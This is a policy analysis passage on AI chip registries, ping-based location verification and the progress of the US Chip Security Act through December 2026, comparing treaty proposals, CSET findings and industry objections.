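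Scher and Thiergart use "High" to mean that they know of no major technical obstacle. They also assume worldwide political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call their estimates quick and preliminary and have low confidence in most of them. Secure chip identities would take one to three years, so a registry that opened within a year would have to rely on weaker identifiers and on people checking the chips. If inspectors could not visit often enough, Scher and Thiergart would add security cameras and monitor everything entering or leaving the data centres.

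They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. The most advanced chips come from a small number of known factories, whereas the world has tens of thousands of data centres, few of which are likely to hold AI chips. Progress in distributed training, which uses several data centres to train one model, also makes the size of any single site less informative.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want governments to be able to halt the training of AI models above a set amount of compute. They propose a global supply registry, in which chipmakers, factories and suppliers would report what they produced and sold. A separate chain-of-custody register would record each finished chip's serial number, successive owners, location and declared use.

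Keeping both would let auditors check one against the other. If a factory reported making 100,000 chips and the custody register listed only 90,000, someone would have to account for the other 10,000. Auditors would also consult customs documents and cloud companies' purchase records. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that without regular checks the custody register might become "symbolic rather than operational".

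Ansari compares 20 hardware-based mechanisms and is a little more cautious about timing. Ansari rates a chip registry "near-term", meaning it needs engineering work but no fundamental research. Several other tools that a treaty would need, such as secure meters that count a chip's computations, are years away. Ansari therefore recommends that countries start coordinating on registry standards now.

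The model for such a registry is nuclear material accounting, in which states declare their material and inspectors check it. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect, because border guards can detect uranium by its radiation but an AI chip gives off nothing distinctive. A chip registry would therefore depend more heavily on honest records and inspections.

Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for international AI agreements and found a chip location registry in seven. The exception in their table is the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues, although its custody register would also record locations.

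Koopmanschap and Barten also expect that governments could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored site. Finding existing chips that have been hidden is much harder. Satellites can reliably identify a data centre with about 10,000 H100s if nobody has tried to conceal it, but the smaller the site, the more it looks like an ordinary building. This is a strong argument for opening a registry before any treaty exists, because inspectors will not have to search later for chips registered at the factory.

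### Chinese chips and Chinese consent

These proposals differ most in what they expect of China. Scher and Thiergart assume that China and the United States would each agree to take part but might then spend billions of dollars on cheating. Chinese chip factories would therefore have to register and accept inspections like any others. This would cover Chinese-made chips, but only after China had consented, which is the hardest step.

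Al Ramiah and colleagues would have a group drawn from the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, but not China, define which chips the registry would cover. The rules would be enforced partly by cutting violators off from chipmaking machines and design software. That threat would have limited force against China, which already cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines.

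Koopmanschap and Barten set politics aside and consider only what is technically possible. Their plan would stop production at any factory that inspectors could not track. Stopping a factory in China would require the Chinese government to agree or be compelled. They do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

Ansari treats the current concentration of chipmaking as temporary. According to one assessment that the paper cites, Chinese chipmaking is generations behind in key areas, but another assessment finds that recent Chinese chips are approaching Western designs. Ansari estimates that the leverage from concentrated production could fade by about 2032, or by 2036 on a more optimistic view.

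Scher and Thiergart think export controls make a treaty easier to verify, because fewer countries end up with large numbers of AI chips. Sastry and colleagues warn that the controls also encourage China to build its own supply chain, which would be harder to govern. China would have little reason to join a registry whose main use was to enforce controls against it.

The United States and its allies could still set up a registry by themselves. According to Epoch AI's sales figures, companies other than Huawei sold about 94 per cent of AI chips between 2022 and late 2025, so an allied registry could record most new chips as they left the factory. It would help catch smugglers, but it could not assure Washington or Beijing that the other was keeping to an agreement on AI.

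## How the registry entered US policy: export notices, location checks and an optional record

In Washington, the idea of a registry, which would record where each chip should be, has stayed tied to concerns about smuggling. Since 2025 it has also become closely linked with location verification, which means any method of checking where a chip physically is after its sale.

Location checks and the registry depend on each other. BIS could not tell from a location signal alone whether an H200 in Shenzhen was there under licence, and the Malaysian shell company's registry entry would have shown nothing wrong while its chips left for China.

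A record also helps to explain why a chip has stopped responding to location checks, which can happen because it broke or somebody unplugged it. At the replacement rate of 0.45 per cent that IAPS cites, about 45,000 of ten million exported chips would stop responding each year for innocent reasons. BIS could rule out many of these if owners had reported the broken chips, and it would know whom to ask about the rest.

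### A duty to notify BIS

In their June 2025 paper, Grunewald and Fist proposed a version of the 2023 registry without its licences or network of inspection offices. BIS would require notification, but not a request for permission, when more than 100 controlled items changed owner or location and the change involved a foreign party or place. Whoever initiated the transaction would have a month to send BIS a standard form, and BIS would store the answers in a database.

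The proposal copies existing reporting duties in US export rules, so BIS could adopt it without a new law or a larger budget. Mitt Romney, then a senator, had raised a similar idea at a hearing in April 2024. Grunewald and Fist expect the cost to companies to be minor, because large sellers already track most of this information and small ones sell few enough chips to fill in the forms by hand.

The threshold is higher than it looks because it counts items in the export category for computers and assemblies that contain controlled chips. If an eight-chip server counted as one item, an order of 100 servers, containing 800 chips, would need no notice. The Malaysian order of 300 servers would have exceeded the threshold, but shell companies could stay below it by splitting their orders.

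The month's delay is another weakness. The servers in the Malaysian case left for China some weeks after they arrived, so BIS might have received the seller's notice after they had gone. The notice would still have helped investigators by naming the buyer and the seller. If a foreign distributor failed to report, BIS could fine it or put it on the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organisations, and advise Nvidia to stop supplying it.

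Without inspections, BIS would rely on what companies chose to report. Grunewald and Fist therefore suggest that BIS could ask the owner of a reported chip to verify the chip's location remotely.

### Measuring distance with a ping

Their preferred method is ping-based location verification. The chip designer, or another trusted party, sets up "landmark" servers at known places outside China. A server sends a chip a fresh random number. The chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. The signature shows which chip replied, and the delay shows the maximum distance it could be from the server.

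If the exchange takes t seconds and the signal travels at speed v, the distance d can be no more than:

d = v × t / 2

Light travels at about 200,000 kilometres a second in optical fibre. If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.004 / 2 = 400 kilometres away. A cautious inspector might allow for a radio link, which carries signals at nearly 300,000 kilometres a second, and raise the limit to 600 kilometres. Hainan, the nearest large part of China, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip is not there.

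An owner can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster than light, so a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply proves very little, because one that takes 30 milliseconds could come from a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, or from one in Johor on a congested network.

The method also gives only a rough location. The 400-kilometre circle around Singapore includes Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra, so a single ping could not confirm that a chip was still at the data centre listed in the registry. More servers would narrow the area. Response times would have to be much shorter near China. Hanoi is about 140 kilometres from the border, so a chip there would have to respond to a server in the same city within about 1.4 milliseconds to show that it had not crossed into China.

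All of this assumes that the secret key stays inside the chip. A smuggler who extracted it could leave a small computer in Malaysia to answer on behalf of a chip in China.

Grunewald and Fist think designers could add the feature to controlled chips by updating their firmware, the low-level software that runs a device. Under their proposal, buyers would verify each chip within a month of shipment and regularly after that. Designers would keep a running list of chips and the companies that bought them, in effect a simple private registry, and would tell BIS when a notable batch went missing.

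### How CSET compared the methods

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared five kinds of location check in an October 2026 report, *Tracking AI Chips*: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes pings, satellite positioning and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to. Feldgoise told Tavenner that a method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The other methods all fell short on security, and some also on accuracy or verifiability.

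The CSET result counts against the random mail-in inspections at the centre of the 2023 CNAS design, which IAPS had rated highly effective three months earlier. CSET and IAPS probably disagree about how well an office can tell the chip it asked for from a substitute. The cryptographic check that IAPS recommends in doubtful cases would make substitution harder. The CSET result also counts against relying on a registry alone, because inventory tools are the closest of the five to a plain ledger.

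The CSET team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modelling what physical inspections and pings would cost and how many diverted chips each would find. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario, probably because an inspector has to travel to every site, while a server can ping another thousand chips for almost nothing.

The result holds under many different assumptions within the model, but nobody has yet tried a mandatory ping system against determined smugglers. Feldgoise says pings have "serious limitations" and recommends supplementing them with physical inspections, especially to follow up leads. He also thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling the added cost of evading the checks would deter.

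### From a location mandate to a choice of methods

Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House and Senate in May 2025. The bill became less specific as it moved through Congress. The original would have required location verification within six months and required exporters to tell BIS whenever a chip stopped confirming that it was outside the countries of concern. By August, an amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2025) gave the Commerce Department a year.

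The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports the bill. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that pings were only one of about four options in this version, and on-site audits were another. In June, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed adding similar text to the House's annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027.

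| Version | Deadline | What exported chips would need |
|---|---|---|
| Original bill, May 2025 | Six months | Location verification |
| Amendment, August 2025 | One year | A security mechanism that permits location verification |
| House committee text, March 2026 | One year | Any of several mechanisms for detecting diversion, "to the maximum extent practicable" |
| Huizenga amendment, June 2026 | One year | Any of several mechanisms, to the extent consistent with Commerce's own recommendations |

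The wording in the last row gives Commerce a lot of discretion. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) would give the department 210 days to recommend mechanisms to Congress, after which it would write rules in line with its own advice. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. It could also accept periodic statements from a US-headquartered company that all its chips were accounted for, if the company kept secure control of them. CSET's stricter advice would initially allow only methods that met all four of its criteria.

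Reporting became optional too. The August 2025 text required Commerce to impose a notification duty on licence holders, whereas under the June 2026 text the final rule "may include" a duty to report failed checks.

Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, makes the good point that the committee text requires only "periodic" audits, not random or short-notice ones, so a smuggler would have time to prepare. Commerce could fix this in its rules. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long. If the June text became law in late December 2026, the first mechanisms would be due by late December 2027. Commerce could take until the end of 2028 to assess improvements to them, and until the end of 2030 to require any.

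### The clause that permits a registry

The June text allows Commerce to create a registry but does not require it to. Under its enforcement powers, the department may "maintain a record of covered integrated circuit products". If it does, the record must include "the location and current end-user of each such product". By contrast, the text says the department "shall require" security mechanisms.

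Huizenga's amendment would also let Commerce verify who owns an exported chip and where it is. The department could demand information for the record from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing or exporting the chips. This power seems broad enough to cover a Malaysian reseller, and would give BIS explicit authority over foreign sales. In 2024, Cheng found no precedent for such authority.

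The record would be less detailed than the registry CNAS designed. It would have to show a chip's current end user and location but not its earlier holders, and the clause does not require anyone to update it at each transfer. Commerce could perhaps fill these gaps by regulation. The text does not direct Commerce to apply any of the requirements to chips inside the United States, so the record, like the CNAS registry, could miss chips bought there and smuggled out.

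### Where the bill stood in December 2026

In mid-July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Chip Security Act would go into the Senate's defence bill through the manager's amendment, a package of agreed changes. The amendment would also include the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict chip sales to China, and the MATCH Act, which deals with chipmaking equipment. Within days, Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

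On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes Scott as the final lawmaker whose approval the package needed, and says that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three bills.

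As of 5 December, the Chip Security Act was not yet law. Its chances looked good because Congress has passed a defence authorisation bill every year for more than 50 years. But negotiators had not released the final text, and the record clause could still change or disappear.

### Can chipmakers do it?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia seems to have been more confident in private. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsors the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* in November that Nvidia's representatives had answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the representatives put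 nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm the account.

Foster has an interest in the bill's success, but Nvidia's own conduct supports the story. On 30 November the company said that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software against smuggling (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and uses signal delays and server operating data to check whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

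After this, it is hard to argue that location checks are infeasible. It is less clear whether they would work against people who tamper with them, and 100,000 GPUs is about 1 per cent of the AI chips that Nvidia and AMD sold between 2022 and late 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing the company's chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In a written statement for the same hearing, he said that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and called for industry and government to share information (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). A government registry would be one way to do that.

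The feasibility objection is weak against a plain ledger, which needs only forms and a database. The main difficulty with a ledger is getting foreign companies to report truthfully.

### Would it make chips less secure?

Nvidia has also argued that building controls into chips would create weaknesses for attackers to exploit. In August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, compared such controls to the Clipper chip, a US encryption device of the 1990s that gave the government a way to read users' messages. Security researchers found flaws in the Clipper chip, and the government abandoned it.

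A ping is much more limited. Grunewald and Fist stress that it would give the designer no access to the owner's other data. Huizenga's text also says that it does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence (which disables a chip outside a permitted area) or physical changes to hardware.

These replies address the comparison to Clipper but not the risk of an ordinary bug. A flaw in firmware that every exported chip had to run could affect millions of chips at once. The June text requires Commerce to consult cybersecurity experts from the start, but it explicitly requires an analysis of new vulnerabilities only in the later assessment, which could come a year after the first mechanisms. A better law would require that analysis before the mandate took effect.

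A registry adds nothing to the chip, so it cannot introduce a bug there. The security risk is instead that its list of data centres could leak.

### Would foreign buyers still trust American chips?

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20 chip and cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Opponents of the bill worry that buyers in other countries will share the suspicion and turn to Chinese suppliers.

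Supporters reply that these buyers would give up a lot of performance. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the bill, quotes former US official Chris McGuire as saying that the best American AI chips are about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and that the gap will reach seventeen times by 2027. Huizenga's text also offers buyers a possible benefit, since Commerce could recommend looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms. If competition from foreign chips made the requirements too burdensome, the department could waive them after giving Congress 30 days' notice.

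Grunewald and Fist describe the ping as a voluntary way for an owner to prove a chip's location, but this is less reassuring once the US government makes that proof a condition of buying the chip.

This objection applies to a plain ledger as well. A Malaysian data centre would have to tell the US government which chips it held and where, even if the chips had no tracking feature. Some countries' privacy or data-localisation laws might forbid sending such records abroad, and the June text requires Commerce to work out how its rules would apply in those countries. The record in the bill would also name the end user, whereas a ping lets an owner show that a chip is outside China without revealing who uses it.
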